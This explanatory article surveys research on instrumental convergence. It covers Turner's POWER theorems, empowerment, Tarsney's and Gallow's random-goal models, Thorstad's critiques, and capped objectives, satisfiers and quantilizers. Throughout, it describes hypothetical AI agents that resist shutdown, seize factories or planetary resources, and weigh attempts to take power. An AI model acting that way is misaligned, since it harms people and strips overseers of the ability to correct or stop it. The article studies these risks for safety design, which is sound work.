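# Objectives That Acquiring Power Undermines

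## When does gaining power work against an agent's objective?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful, especially resources and survival. Machines that play chess, make paperclips and prove theorems have very different goals, but each would do its job better with more computers, more energy and more time before someone switches it off. Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI start from this claim. People can use it to predict what a very capable machine would do even when nobody knows its goal. The prediction is unwelcome because people need the same resources and want to remain able to switch the machine off.

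The claim allows exceptions. Some goals can be finished, and others depend only on what happens before a deadline. A designer might also penalize the agent for every change it makes to the world, give it a goal that being shut down would satisfy, or score it higher when the people around it have more power. These goals may not remove the motive to gain power as clearly as they seem to, partly because people often confuse three cases. The agent may gain little from more power, gain nothing, or lose by it, and only in the last case does it have a reason to turn power down.

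### Where the claim comes from

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives" to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. A drive here is a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and it need not involve any feeling. The running example in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a chess robot. The robot can't play chess once someone turns it off, so any plan that ends that way scores very low on its own scale, and it will act to prevent being turned off even if nobody programmed it to fear death. The same reasoning applies to acquiring space, time, free energy and matter, because they help with "almost all goals".

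Omohundro later reduced the argument to a set of conditionals in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). According to the one about resources, a system should acquire more of them if it aims to play chess well and if having more would improve its play. The second condition is easy to overlook, and every exception is a case where it is false. The argument gives an agent no reason to acquire resources that would not help it achieve its goal, and it implies that the agent should refuse resources that would get in the way.

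The term "instrumental convergence" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom argues that some instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Because the thesis is about a wide range of goals, a few counterexamples don't refute it, but they could still matter to someone who wants to build a safe machine and needs only one goal that works.

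Bostrom argued that once a machine can build a space probe that copies itself, a single launch can secure a large part of the observable universe, so expansion is worthwhile even if the agent places almost no value on each extra planet. A machine that cared only about its home planet could still use resources from elsewhere to build computers that plan for the planet and defences that guard it. Bostrom allowed that some agents might stay put, because expansion may take too much investment or competitors may already hold everything within reach. A footnote on why an unrivalled superintelligence might leave some technology undeveloped adds three more reasons: it has no use for the technology, development would take too many resources, or one of its final values requires it to abstain. Only the last reason depends entirely on the agent's objective, since a technology can become easier to develop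 or more useful.

Alexander Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the standard worry about power-seeking AI with a thought experiment by Marvin Minsky. A machine that must prove a mathematical conjecture turns the entire Earth into computers to maximize its chance of finding a proof. It does this not out of ill will but because leaving resources for people would lower that chance. Turner holds that most possible objectives would also lead an agent to seek power. How many do is a mathematical question, and philosophers still argue about it. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to test the thesis and found that agents with random desires lean toward only some kinds of choice, including choices that leave less to chance.

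### Agents, rewards and values

In this literature, an agent is any system that chooses actions according to how well they serve a goal. A utility function represents the goal by giving each possible outcome a score, with better outcomes scoring higher. When an action's outcome is uncertain, the agent multiplies each possible outcome's score by its probability and adds the results to get the action's expected utility. A rational agent, in the textbook sense, takes the action with the highest expected utility.

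Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from numerical rewards, uses a more detailed model called a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent receives as its reward whenever it is in that state. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state.

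An agent receives rewards over time, and a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t, so a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its weight when γ is 0.9 and about 90 per cent when γ is 0.99. A steady reward of 1 per step forever is worth 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in that state and follows that policy. The optimal value, V*, is the value under the best policy.

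Utility functions score whole outcomes and reward functions score steps along the way, but the argument uses both to express the agent's objective in numbers. The theory also assumes that the agent pursues exactly the objective those numbers express, which is a large assumption for a trained system.

### Two ways to measure power

Money, rank and physical strength are all power in the everyday sense, and none of them fits neatly into a Markov decision process. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, borrowed a view from philosophy, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and made a formula of it. Take a state s. Imagine many different reward functions, work out how well an agent could do from s under each of them, and average:

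POWER(s) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over reward functions, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor in front keeps the result on the scale of a single step's reward. Without it, the total would grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A terminal state, one the agent can never leave, has POWER 1/2 because the agent collects the same reward forever and the average reward is 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay for good or step to one other state and stay there has POWER 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. If the agent can choose among three states to stay in, POWER is 3/4. If the terminal state stands for shutdown, shutdown has the least POWER of the three, although the formula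 has no term for survival. Each added option raises POWER by less, first by 1/6 and then by 1/12, but the increase never reaches zero.

POWER has weaknesses as a measure, most of which Turner and colleagues pointed out themselves. It depends on which reward functions go into the average. If all the weight is on a function that rewards only being in the shutdown state, shutdown has the most POWER of any state. The measure also assumes that the agent acts optimally. In one of their examples, the agent chooses between two junctions. The first leads easily to two end states. The second leads to three, but reaching either of two of them requires one exact action out of 10 to the power of 10 billion. POWER is higher at the second junction, though no real agent would ever find those actions. By the same logic, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win the jackpot. Turner and colleagues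 suggest fixing this by using the best policy the agent knows instead of the best policy that exists.

Another example is more relevant to exceptions to instrumental convergence, because it shows that gaining more ability to achieve goals in general can leave an agent with a worse result on the goal it has. An agent can go to a junction with three lasting options or take a more direct route to a junction with two of those three. The larger junction has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3). But if rewards are random, the direct route is the best choice two times out of three, because the larger junction is a detour for an agent that wants one of the two nearer options.

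Empowerment, the older measure, leaves goals out altogether. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it with the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes without a bottle in sight, and the measure aims to capture that general preparedness. It treats the world as a communication channel. The agent's actions go in at one end, what its sensors pick up some steps later comes out at the other, and empowerment is the capacity of the channel in bits:

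empowerment = max I(S; A)

The mutual information, I(S; A), is how much the later sensor reading S reveals, on average, about which actions A the agent took. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing actions, so the result describes the influence the agent could have, whatever it actually does. In a world without randomness, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. For example, an agent in a grid maze that can move in four directions or stand still has a one-step empowerment of log₂ 5, about 2.3 bits, in an open square. In a corner, where two of the moves run into walls, it has log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits. An agent whose actions change nothing it can perceive has zero empowerment, which Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to death.

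Empowerment measures how much an agent can affect, which can differ from how much it can achieve. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an extreme example. A person has four possible goals and three moves, and a robot decides which controls respond. Under one policy, the robot blocks every route to the goals and leaves the person seven switches that have no effect on any of them. The person can flip one switch or none at each move, and these eight choices over three moves give 9 bits of empowerment but no chance of attaining a goal. Under the other policy, the switches are dead and the person can attain any of the four goals with certainty. Empowerment is then only about 3.7 bits, so a robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the first policy.

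Measuring empowerment also requires choosing how many steps ahead to look and which parts of the world count. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which empowerment alternates between values forever, depending on whether the number of steps is even or odd. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the second choice explicit with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the state the agent seeks to control. If the sensor leaves out the agent's bank balance, gaining a fortune increases the agent's empowerment only through the money's effects on the parts the sensor includes.

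### Four ways an objective can respond to power

POWER and empowerment both leave out the agent's actual goal because power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, whatever the agent's own may be. Let U(k) be the best expected score the agent can reach on its own objective when it holds k units of resources. Whether power helps or hurts the agent depends on how U(k) changes as k grows.

In the classic case, the utility an agent can achieve keeps rising as it gains power. For example, an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips that ever exist can use each extra factory or planet to make more paperclips.

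An agent that must make exactly a hundred paperclips, by contrast, has a capped objective, meaning that it can reach a best possible level beyond which more adds nothing. It soon has all the wire it needs, and further resources can only reduce the remaining risk of failure. U(k) still rises, but by smaller and smaller steps. Bostrom's machine that cares about only one planet also has a capped objective. Such an agent still benefits from more resources, so it will acquire them if the drawbacks of doing so are small enough.

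U(k) can also be flat, for example when success is already certain or when time will run out before new resources could help. The agent then has no reason to seek power or avoid it. This is a weak safeguard, because any small side benefit of power would be enough to make the agent seek it.

The remaining objectives are those on which U(k) falls. An objective is power-averse if the agent scores lower when it gains power, other things equal. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives two early examples, the goals of using as few resources as possible and of being as unintelligent as possible. The first goal gives an agent reason to stay inactive if it covers only the agent's own use of resources, but reason to take control of the world if it covers everyone's.

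Capped goals and goals with deadlines are not strictly power-averse, though people often call them "safe" as if they were. Suppose that an agent gives up nothing to acquire resources and that its objective doesn't depend on who holds them. Whatever the agent could do with k units it can also do with k+1, by leaving one unused, so U(k), the best score it can achieve with k units, never falls as k grows. Bostrom notes a parallel result for knowledge. In formal models, information never has negative value, provided that knowledge has no final value for the agent and other agents cannot look inside it.

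Similar conditions apply to power, and they show where to look for exceptions. U(k) can fall because getting the resources takes time or effort, or because other agents notice and react. These reasons depend on the agent's circumstances, so an agent that avoids gaining power because of them will stop avoiding it once they no longer apply. U(k) can also fall because the objective itself counts holding power as a loss. That reason to refuse power remains for as long as the agent has the objective, even if its circumstances change.

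### One hundred paperclips

Suppose, for example, that an agent must make 100 paperclips. It scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so its expected score is its chance of success. Before it starts, it may acquire up to two units of extra resources, such as a spare machine and then a second inspection line. Its chance of success is 0.9 with no extra units, 0.99 with one and 0.999 with two. The designer can either let the agent acquire units without a penalty or deduct a fixed amount from its score for each one.

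| Extra units (k) | Score with no charge | Score with a charge of 0.05 per unit | Score with a charge of 0.10 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | **0.900** | **0.900** |
| 1 | 0.990 | **0.940** | 0.890 |
| 2 | **0.999** | 0.899 | 0.799 |

With no charge, the agent does best with two units and would take a third if one were available. The cap on the objective doesn't prevent this, because each unit removes nine tenths of the remaining risk and some risk always remains. Safety engineers count reliability in "nines", which *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defines as −log₁₀(1−p) for a success probability p. On that scale, the agent starts with one nine and gains another with each unit. Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips to make likewise keeps checking its finished work as long as checking has no downside.

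With a charge of 0.05 per unit, the agent still has a motive to gain power, but it stops after one unit. The first unit raises its chance of success by 0.09, which is more than the charge, while the second would add only 0.009. The agent finishes with a net score of 0.94. At a charge of 0.10, even the first unit adds less than the charge, so the agent does best with nothing extra.

The charge must therefore exceed the gain from the first unit, here 0.09, to keep the agent from acquiring anything. A smaller charge only limits how much it acquires. If further units are available at the same rate of improvement, the agent would stop at two units with a charge of 0.001 per unit, and at five with a charge of a millionth. The objective is power-averse at all these charges, because when two outcomes have the same number of paperclips, the one with fewer units scores higher. An agent with a power-averse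 objective can still seek power when doing so adds more to its score than the charge subtracts.

The penalty needed to deter the agent also depends on the task. If the agent's unaided chance of success were 0.5 and one extra unit raised it to 0.99, the gain would be 0.49, and the earlier penalty of 0.10 would no longer deter it. A designer who fixes the penalty in advance has to guess how well the agent can do without help. The penalty is most likely to be too small on hard tasks, where people most want a capable machine.

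Changing the objective can alter this calculation even more. Suppose the agent makes batches until its first failure and scores 1 for each batch it completes. With the same chances per batch as before, the expected scores are now 9, 99 and 999. The first unit therefore adds 90 points and the second adds 900, which makes a charge of 0.10 negligible. Hendrycks and Mazeika make the corresponding point about catastrophes that would end everything. Each additional nine of reliability makes the expected lifetime ten times longer, so the returns do not fall off steeply.

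The example makes the designer's task easier by giving k as a known number. A real machine could gain power through money, access, copies of itself or influence over people, and a penalty deters only the gains that the designer's measure detects. Impact penalties are attempts to build such a measure. They reduce the agent's reward in proportion to how much it changes the world or its own abilities.

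## How rare are objectives that do not reward power?

An objective that gives an agent no use for power is easy to write, such as a reward of 1 for being switched off and 0 for everything else. Estimating what share of possible objectives work this way is harder, and the share matters because a designer who misses the intended objective will end up with a different one. Turner and colleagues, whose POWER formula averages over many reward functions, also proved a theorem about how many of those functions give an agent reason to keep its options open.

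### Reshuffling the rewards

Their example is a world with eight states. The agent starts in the middle, where it can shut down for good, enter a room on the left, or enter a room on the right. It can't come back from either room. Each room has an entrance, where the agent can't stay, and two further states. In the right room, it can stay in either of those two. In the left room, it can stay in only one of them and can visit the other at most every second step.

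Assigning any list of eight rewards to the eight states in every possible order produces a set of reward functions that Turner and colleagues call an orbit. The functions in an orbit differ only in which state gets which reward.

The proof matches each state in the left room with a counterpart in the right room: entrance with entrance, a state where the agent can settle with another such state, and the remaining two with each other. Everything the agent can do on the left, it can also do with the counterparts on the right, so the right room contains a copy of the left one. It also offers something extra, because the agent can settle in both of its inner states. Now suppose some arrangement of rewards makes the left room strictly better, and swap the rewards of every matched pair. The values of the rooms then obey

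new right ≥ old left > old right ≥ new left

After the swap, the right room is worth at least what the left room was worth before, because it has a copy of every option in the left room. The left room is worth no more than the right room was, because its options match only some of the right room's. So the swap turns every arrangement that favours the left room into one that favours the right. No two arrangements turn into the same one, because repeating the swap restores the original. So at least as many arrangements favour the right room as the left.

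In the theorem, "most" means that in every orbit, whatever the eight numbers are, at least as many arrangements favour the larger region as favour the smaller. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that the larger region can tie but never lose.

The result about shutdown also requires that the agent maximize its average reward over the long run, so that only where it ends up matters. The proof then swaps the shutdown state's reward with that of a state where the agent could have settled instead. By contrast, an agent with a discount factor of zero considers only the next state's reward, and if rewards are random and independent, it is as likely to go left as right.

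Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives an exception for this world, the reward function (3,0,0,2,2,0,1,1). The reward is 3 for shutdown and 0 for the starting state. The left room gives 0 at its entrance and 2 in each inner state, and the right room gives 0 at its entrance and 1 in each inner state. In the long run the agent averages 3 per step if it shuts down, 2 in the left room and 1 in the right room, so it shuts down.

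These eight numbers have 1,680 distinct arrangements. Judged by long-run average reward, shutdown is the only best choice in 321 of them, the left room in 417 and the right room in 681. The other 261 are ties, and shutdown shares first place in 149 of those. So shutdown is the only best choice in about one arrangement in five, and it is worse than at least one other choice in 72 per cent.

### Larger worlds and weaker agents

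Objectives that do not reward power become rarer as the agent can reach more states. If it can end up in shutdown or in any of n other states, and all the rewards differ, shutdown has the highest reward in one of every n+1 arrangements of those rewards. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a general version: when a larger set of outcomes contains n copies of a smaller set, at least n times as many arrangements favour the larger set. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, where the player can die to a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. If these outcomes are assigned utilities of 10, 5 and 0, death has the highest utility in two of the six possible orders.

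The 2022 paper also drops the assumption that the agent finds the best policy. It assumes only that the agent's decision-making procedure is "retargetable", meaning that reshuffling the procedure's settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Utility maximizers are retargetable, as are some learning algorithms that make mistakes, but a program that always makes the same move is not.

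Turner and Tadepalli's longer example is Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player explores rooms and collects treasure. DQN, an early deep learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could get it to go elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, can learn to fetch items from the whole level. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will in general be more retargetable, and that this will make power-seeking more common. The argument is only semi-formal, but it raises a real difficulty for designers, because people want general-purpose systems so that they can direct them to many different tasks.

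The count also depends on whether the rewards attach to moves or to where the player ends up. A player on the game's opening screen has five possible moves. If the rewards attach to the moves and all differ, "down" is the best move in only a fifth of the arrangements. But if the rewards attach to where the player ends up, and every move except "down" leads to death, then "down" is best in most arrangements because it leads to many more endings.

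The reward function that rewards only shutdown is an exception in every world of this kind where the agent can shut down. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that their count gives every arrangement equal weight, while designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that finding one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard, but the theorem provides no evidence of how hard.

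### Random goals in a decision tree

Theorems about Markov decision processes assume that an agent's goals can be expressed as a sum of step-by-step rewards. Tarsney (2025) drops this assumption in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* In this model, the agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes, and only the outcome has utility. Tarsney represents ignorance of the agent's goals by a random utility function. Each outcome is equally likely to get a high score, any pattern of scores is possible, and the outcomes almost never all get the same score.

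Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. Tarsney equates power with having a larger set of lotteries to choose from, and compares the sets in four ways.

| Position A gives more power than position B if | A random agent offered both |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others besides | is more likely to choose A |
| A's lotteries extend past B's in every direction | chooses A with probability 1 |
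| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others besides, once someone relabels the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose A |
| A's lotteries extend past B's in every direction once someone relabels the outcomes | is more likely to choose A |

Survival usually counts as power even without relabelling, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery over outcomes left, and a surviving agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing. If money or computing power helped with every possible goal, it would expand the agent's set of available lotteries in every direction. Any agent that cares about outcomes at all would then accept some small risk to get it.

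Real options are seldom so easy to compare, because each one usually closes off something that another leaves open. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/4, with 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that likes every outcome but one gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 11/12 from the second. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second. Which option gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goal. An agent with a capped objective that many outcomes satisfy is like the agent that dislikes only one outcome. It has some use for protection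 against bad outcomes but little use for the ability to bring about rare ones.

The problem of ranking options largely disappears when power is nearly absolute. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty and would have every lottery available, so no position could be better for it, whatever its goal. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because expected utility changes smoothly as the lotteries change. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is a better guide to agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than to agents in a world of many rivals, where pursuing power is risky and means giving up other things they may want. Even agents with a good chance of near-absolute power might not pursue it if their prospects were already very good or they had to give up a great deal.

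One agent's power, in this sense, need not reduce another's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza, each so deferential that any of them could change the order by asking, so they all have absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, and Tarsney leaves open how often an agent that seeks power would also have reason to take it from others.

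### What random desires favour

Gallow also starts with random desires but draws a less alarming conclusion. Gallow's agent can care about the whole course of events, including its own actions, so any available act is uniquely best for infinitely many sets of desires. With n acts to choose from, a random agent has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of picking any given one, which is a quarter for three acts and an eighth for four. Objectives that do not reward power are therefore not especially rare in small decisions, though the guaranteed minimum is close to zero when the agent has dozens of options.

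An agent with random preferences is equally likely to prefer either of two acts in a one-off choice. Biases appear when it has more options or will face further choices later. An act with only one possible result has the value of a single random draw, while an act with many possible results has the average value of many draws, which is usually middling. The act with one possible result is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. This creates a bias towards leaving less to chance, which is hardly a bias towards power. For example, a machine may find the results of redesigning its own mind harder to predict than those of leaving it unchanged, so this bias could count against the redesign.

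Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent will choose between prizes a and b, and can first alter its desires so that it will certainly choose a. If it leaves them alone, it gets whichever prize it prefers now. It therefore compares the value of altering its desires and getting a with the higher of two other values: keeping its desires and getting a, or keeping them and getting b. If all three values are independent draws from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times out of three.

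The same comparison produces a bias towards having more choices later, which comes closest to the result of Turner and colleagues. Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival. For example, an agent might choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, which carries a one-in-six chance of death. Each time it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most possible plans begin with roulette, so an agent that picks a whole plan at random and sticks to it will probably pull the trigger.

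The case is artificial, since only the dangerous option leads to further choices. Death ends every later choice, so in more ordinary settings the bias will usually favour staying alive. But Gallow is right that the direction of the bias depends on the situation, and this matters most for the fear that machines will get rid of people. A future without people might give a machine more choices because nobody could switch it off, or fewer because no other agents would force decisions on it.

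### From useful power to catastrophic power

A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, as Gallow points out, yet few people try to become billionaires. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on how useful it would be, the effort and sacrifice required, the chance of failure and the alternatives. Thorstad adds that a person with many uses for money might still refuse to rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, out of concern for other people and the law.

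Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that many will pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity. Arguments for existential risk from power-seeking AI need the third claim. Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues argue instead that agents will resist being shut down. That would help explain why people couldn't stop a machine that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to nation-states, which can seek power without obliterating every competitor, perhaps because they also care a little about people elsewhere. Even the first claim may need more support. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it means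 for an action to "promote" a goal.

In one objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a region called Dreamland. The agent can move freely among Dreamland's many states but can never leave, and all it does there is something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of each room, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour Dreamland over either room. For example, if the two rooms together offer three states to settle in and Dreamland offers 97, the highest of 100 random rewards has a 97% chance of being in Dreamland.

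If agents really would go to Dreamland, designers could make them safe by giving them a Dreamland. Thorstad thinks a sophisticated agent would more likely see that sheep-counting states are much alike and value them all about the same. In that case, the number of states doesn't reliably predict what an agent will do, and it can't be used to show that agents will avoid shutdown either.

Defenders of the counting argument can reply that they should count the differences an objective could plausibly depend on, instead of states. Turner and Tadepalli do something similar in part of their work on Montezuma's Revenge, where the reward depends only on which items the player holds. A thousand rooms in which the player holds the same items then count as one outcome. Dreamland would also count as one outcome, while the world outside would still offer many. This reply works, but its defenders can no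 longer claim to assume nothing about the agent's goals. They assume that the goals concern things like keys and swords, or factories and money. This is true of most tasks people set, but it is an empirical fact about those tasks rather than a theorem.

Thorstad also objects that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its goals. The agent with rewards (3,0,0,2,2,0,1,1) shuts down, even though most rearrangements of its rewards would lead it to do something else. It also doesn't follow that the agent could easily have had one of those other goals. For example, Thorstad would help an old lady across the street and would not rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most rearrangements of Thorstad's values would then favour a crime, but Thorstad would be no more likely to commit one.

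The count matters only when an agent's goal is uncertain, and what it predicts then depends on how training selects goals. Thorstad expects capable systems to learn roughly the right goals, partly because language models already understand morality well. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused and gave sensible reasons, but this is weak evidence about what a system would do if it had the means. Turner notes that a machine could know exactly what people wanted and still not do it, because it might not have that as its objective.

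Tarsney instead replies that the argument for concern doesn't require most objectives to reward power, because even odds that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be enough to worry about. Tarsney does not claim that real goals will be anything like random, so the even odds are an illustration, not an estimate.

### Weighing motives and options together

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whose argument for existential risk is one of Thorstad's main targets, claims only that agents with problematic goals will generally have reasons to gain power "other things equal". In his account, dangerous power-seeking requires a system that not only has a goal that power would serve, but also makes plans and acts on them. Its goals must concern what happens in the world, far enough ahead for power to be useful. Taking power must also rank above all its other options, given all of its motives.

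Suppose an attempt to take power is worth 1 to an agent if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, minus 0.05 either way because the agent slightly dislikes taking power. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected value is p − 0.05. If the agent's best peaceful option is worth 0.2, it will make the attempt whenever p exceeds 0.25. If the peaceful option is worth 0.96, it will never try, even when success is certain. The aversion does little to deter the agent in the first case, but in the second it prevents attempts the agent would otherwise make when p exceeds 0.96.

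This supports Thorstad's point that useful power is not always worth taking, but it weakens the comparison with people who wouldn't rob a bank. People rarely have a near-certain chance of enormous gains if they ignore their scruples, whereas a very capable machine might. A designer can't tell whether an objective is safe from one part of it alone, such as a cap or a dislike of power. Its safety also depends on what the agent could get peacefully and how likely it would be to succeed by force.

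### What the counts mean for a designer

The counting results are most useful as a warning about mistakes. If an error in training replaced the intended objective with a random rearrangement of it, the new objective would probably reward staying switched on and keeping options open. The results don't show that a safe objective is impossible, or even hard to write down.

Smaller errors can be much less dangerous. In Thorstad's example, there are 28 ways to swap the rewards of two states, and shutdown remains the best choice after 21 of them. The other seven move the reward of 3 away from shutdown. The agent's choice also stays the same if every reward is off by less than 0.5, because shutdown leads the next best option by a full point. So an objective can be a rare exception among all possible objectives and still remain one despite the errors a designer is likely to make. Whether training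 produces small errors or replaces the objective entirely is an empirical question that counting objectives cannot settle.

An exception must also hold when the agent discovers new options. In the example, shutting down is best because neither room gives a reward above 2, but a more capable agent might find a third room that gives 4. A cap on the reward would keep any new room from being better than shutting down if shutting down already gave the maximum.

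## Does a goal that can be finished remove the motive to expand?

A cap removes the use for further resources only if the agent can be sure it has reached the cap. In the eight-state world it always can, because it knows which state it is in and the reward for that state. Outside such a model, an agent has to judge whether it has finished from cameras, records and its own memory, any of which could be wrong. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) bases its objection to finishable goals on that uncertainty.

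### Reasons to keep checking

Bostrom's machine must make exactly one million paperclips, but it has a reason to keep acting after it reaches a million. A careful reasoner never gives zero probability to the possibility that it hallucinated making the paperclips or that its memories are false. The machine can therefore expect a slightly higher score if it builds more infrastructure and continues to act than if it stops. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's guide to this part of Bostrom's book, uses his term "infrastructure profusion" for the result, in which the machine turns most resources into infrastructure for its goal, at people's expense.

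The agent can have several doubts, and they call for different remedies.

| What the agent may doubt | What would reduce the doubt |
|---|---|
| The count: it may have missed some paperclips or counted some twice | Counting again |
| The quality: some paperclips may not meet the specification | Finer measuring instruments |
| Its senses and memory: a camera may be faulty, or a record false | New instruments that share no parts with the old ones, and study of its own workings |
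| The future: rust, thieves or accidents may destroy the paperclips | Guards, walls, spare parts and stores of energy |

Repeated recounts soon add little. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it has miscounted, and that a recount catches an existing miscount nine times out of ten and never raises a false alarm. After one clean recount, the chance of a miscount is about 1 in 1,000, and after six it is about 1 in 100 million. As with the spare machines and inspection lines earlier, the gains shrink without reaching zero, so an agent with nothing else to do keeps recounting.

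If the agent only needed to recount, it could stay in its warehouse and do no harm. Shared faults make it more dangerous. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-million chance that a defect in the cameras distorts every count in the same way. Recounting with those cameras can't lower that chance. After six recounts, the cameras are a hundred times more likely than a miscount to be the problem, and the agent can reduce that doubt only by building new equipment. The new equipment may have defects too, so the agent has a reason to keep expanding.

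As Bostrom acknowledged, the agent stops checking once the downside of another check outweighs the benefit. If each recount subtracts a millionth of the value of success, it stops after four. People stop checking because it takes time from their other aims. An agent with a single capped goal has no other aims, so its designer has to add a penalty for checking.

The danger of expanding can give the agent some reason not to. Trying to turn the planet into a machine for checking its work might provoke people into destroying the factory, and the chance of that is surely higher than 1 in 100 million. The deterrent is stronger if the agent must make a million paperclips every year, since a failed attempt would also jeopardize production in later years. But it weakens as the agent becomes better able to defeat resistance, which is when people would most want to rely on it.

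Another repair is to ask for less certainty. *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, an online post about Bostrom's example, considers changing the goal from "achieve G" to "achieve G with probability p". It rejects the change because the agent would never be fully certain of having reached p. This objection works if p is part of the goal, because the agent then tries to maximize the chance that it has really reached p and can always doubt that it has. But if p is part of the decision rule, the agent stops once its estimate of the probability of G reaches p. Even if that estimate is wrong, the rule gives the agent no reason to keep improving it.

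### Stopping at "good enough"

A satisficer accepts any option whose expected score meets a set standard. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisfice" for the way people settle for a good-enough answer. A satisficer differs from a maximizer of a capped objective, although both have some notion of "enough". The maximizer's cap applies to outcomes, so if the cap is one million paperclips, a second million is worth nothing to it. But it still ranks every plan by its chance of success and chooses the best one.

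| Plan | Chance of success | Maximizer with a capped objective | Satisficer with a standard of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the paperclips and stop | 0.97 | Rejects | Accepts |
| Make them and hire a firm to count them | 0.99 | Rejects | Accepts |
| Make them and seize the world's factories to build inspection equipment | 0.9999 | Chooses | Accepts |

The satisficer doesn't have to seize the factories, but its rule doesn't penalize doing so. Its choice depends on the order in which it considers plans. If it considers simple plans first and takes the first one that meets its standard, it makes the paperclips and stops. If its planner is a powerful search program that proposes the highest-scoring plan first, it seizes the factories, as the maximizer would. It could also meet its standard by building a maximizer to do the job.

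The choice of standard also matters, because at 0.995 only the seizure passes. A designer who asks for slightly more reliability than quiet plans can deliver has unintentionally required an extreme plan. Satisficing ensures only that the expected score meets the standard, provided the estimates are right and some available plan is good enough, and it places no limit on side effects.

### Sampling from trusted actions

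A satisficer needs some reason to prefer ordinary plans. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offered one in *Quantilizers* (2016), which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced. A quantilizer starts with a probability distribution over actions that its designers trust, such as how likely people in its place would be to take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its probability in the trusted distribution. With q = 1, it imitates people. As q approaches zero, it approaches a maximizer limited to actions people might take.

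The safety guarantee follows from the sampling. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The actions it keeps have a total probability of q under D, so it divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. It gives every other action zero probability. (An action that straddles the cut-off gets something in between.) So for every action

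Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the cost of any harm that action a does and the utility function leaves out, with c(a) never below zero. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D

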